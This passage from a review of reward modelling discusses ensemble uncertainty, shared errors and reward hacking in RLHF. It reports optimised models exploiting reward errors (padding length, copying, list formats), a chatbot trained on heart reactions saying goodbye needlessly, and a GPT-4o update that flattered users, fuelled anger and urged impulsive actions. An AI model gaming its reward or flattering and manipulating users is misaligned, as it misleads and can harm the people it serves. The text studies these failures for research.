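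These results support penalising uncertainty when labels are noisy, but random reversals are easy for an ensemble to handle. They have no pattern, so five models are unlikely to learn the same mistakes from them. If the raters had consistently preferred confident answers, all five models could have learned to reward confidence.

### Errors that all the models share

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used real human preferences for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion. For each task and model size, they trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, for a total of 25 reward models. These had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But when two reward models built on different language models each chose the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more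 than half the time.

An ensemble of reward models worked better when its members started from different language models than when they shared a starting point. In the task of summarising online posts, with the largest reward models, optimised summaries beat the original model's 90.0% of the time when the ensemble's members had different starting points, 87.3% when they shared one, and 85.3% with a single reward model. An even larger reward model trained on the same data judged the summaries, so it may have made some of the same mistakes.

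The team also found five habits that the ensembles did not prevent:

- The chatbot wrote about half of its answers as lists, although only about 8% of the answers in the human data had that format.
- Summaries of online posts became twice as long.
- The longest sequence they shared with the original post also doubled.
- Summaries trained to be factually consistent became much shorter.
- They also left out more of the numbers.

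Human raters had only slightly preferred longer summaries and more copying. Optimisation turned these slight preferences into large changes because every model in the ensemble rewarded length and copying. Ensembles tend to show uncertainty about close decisions but too little about outputs far from the training data, where all the models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why disagreement is a poor guide to this danger. They divide each model's error into a part that all the models share and a part of its own. As with raters, averaging reduces only each model's own part. Disagreement also depends only on that part. Consider two ensembles of five models in which each model has a total error variance of 1:

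| | Mostly shared errors | Separate errors |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the shared part | 0.80 | 0.00 |
| Variance of each model's own part | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Disagreement among the models | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Error variance of the average score | 0.84 | 0.20 |

A developer who penalises disagreement would mark down the second ensemble's scores five times as much as the first's, although the second's average is much more accurate. Afrin and Shihab also bound the expected overestimate of the best of K outputs by √(2 × error variance × log K) when errors have light tails and no constant offset. For the best of 100, the bound is 2.8 for the first ensemble and 1.4 for the second. It grows slowly with K, so searching 10,000 outputs raises the first ensemble's bound only to 3.9.

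The models' scores provably cannot reveal the error that all models in the ensemble share, for the same reason that ratings alone cannot separate utility from a bias that all raters share. Detecting this error requires evidence from outside the ensemble or an extra assumption.

Noise in the outside measurement can also look like an error that all the models share. Suppose the shared error has a variance of 0.3 and the developer compares the models with one outside judge whose own errors have a variance of 0.5. The shared error then appears to have a variance of 0.8. With two outside judges whose errors are independent, the developer can measure the models' errors against each judge and take the covariance between the two sets, which recovers 0.3. Afrin and Shihab suggest pairing different kinds of evidence, such as an exact check of correctness and a separate judge, because two similar language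 models may make the same mistakes.

### Better estimates of uncertainty

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) tries to make the uncertainty estimates more accurate. It trains a reward model to predict several quantiles of the reward distribution instead of only its centre. The median is the score, and the width of the interval around it measures uncertainty. The method adjusts the intervals so that they contain the stated share of outcomes, then uses their width to stabilise reinforcement learning.

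Such guarantees normally apply to outputs that resemble the ones used for the adjustment, but optimisation produces outputs unlike those. If the method were fitted directly to human ratings, the interval would also widen when people disagreed about a familiar answer. Penalising wide intervals would then lower the scores of controversial answers as well as poorly understood ones.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares methods on accuracy and the quality of their uncertainty estimates. It leaves out tests in which a language model trains against the rewards, because other features of the training could obscure differences between the methods. This is a sensible way to compare estimates, but a method that ranks well may still fail to prevent the habits that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

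More caution may not reduce the problem. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a language model closer to its starting point in initial training can make it exploit reward errors more in later training, when it produces unfamiliar outputs. This challenges the assumption that such caution makes further training safer. The experiment used an ensemble of three small reward models, so the result may not hold for larger ones, but it is still a reason to test the whole sequence of training rather than each stage separately.

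The evidence therefore best supports using uncertainty estimates to reduce damage from errors that differ between reward models, as in the experiments with reversed labels. The estimates cannot reliably detect errors that come from the raters and affect every model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, still lists when it is safe to optimise an estimated reward among the field's most important open problems.

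### Optimising for likes

The probability of a like cannot exceed 100%, so a system trained on it cannot earn an unlimited reward from one extreme output. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the worst case they describe. This works only if the developer uses the probability as the reward, because the classifier's raw score, the logit, has no upper limit.

The bound does not stop a system from winning more approval with a worse answer. Suppose the cutoff is 7 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. An honest answer worth 7 gets a like 50% of the time. A flattering answer worth 6.5 gets a like 69% of the time, because the flattery makes it seem one point better than it is. Both probabilities are far below the limit, so training still pushes the system towards flattery.

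A cutoff does not discourage extremes when likes are rare. Raising an answer's utility by one standard deviation of the noise can increase the chance of a like from 50% to 84%, which is less than double. The same improvement increases a 0.1% chance to 1.8%, about 18 times as high. As with other cutoffs, a system far below the cutoff has an incentive to take risks.

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta chatbot on "Love Reactions", heart emojis that users attached to about 0.1% of messages. They first trained a classifier on a million examples to predict which messages would get a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot that had not been optimised for hearts, the classifier's average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in the rate of hearts.

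They then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter model. The rewards for helpfulness and safety had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three, but the weight on the predicted chance of a heart differed. Each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
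| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart, probably because people often use a heart to end a pleasant conversation. The most heavily optimised version sometimes said goodbye repeatedly for no good reason, for example when a user typed gibberish. Both optimised versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

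The main problem here is that hearts measure only part of what makes an answer useful. The optimiser's curse matters less, because optimising the classifier's predictions did raise the rate of hearts by 28%. Han and colleagues found that the classifier was poor at telling factual answers from false ones and sometimes penalised appropriate refusals. Predicting hearts more accurately would not correct either problem. Han and colleagues suggest optimising hearts only among answers that the helpfulness model already scores highly, instead of adding the two rewards.

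OpenAI had a more serious problem with a GPT-4o update that it finished releasing on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. But the update changed several things at once, including the use of memory and fresher data, and OpenAI has not published an experiment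 that separates their effects. The thumbs ratings probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can say how much.

The tests before release could not have settled the matter either. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users, and the results were good on thumbs ratings, choices between answers and product use. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the users seemed to like it. If people give a thumbs-up to flattery, they do so in the test as well as in the training data, so a larger test would only have measured their approval more precisely. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and said afterwards that it was adding one.
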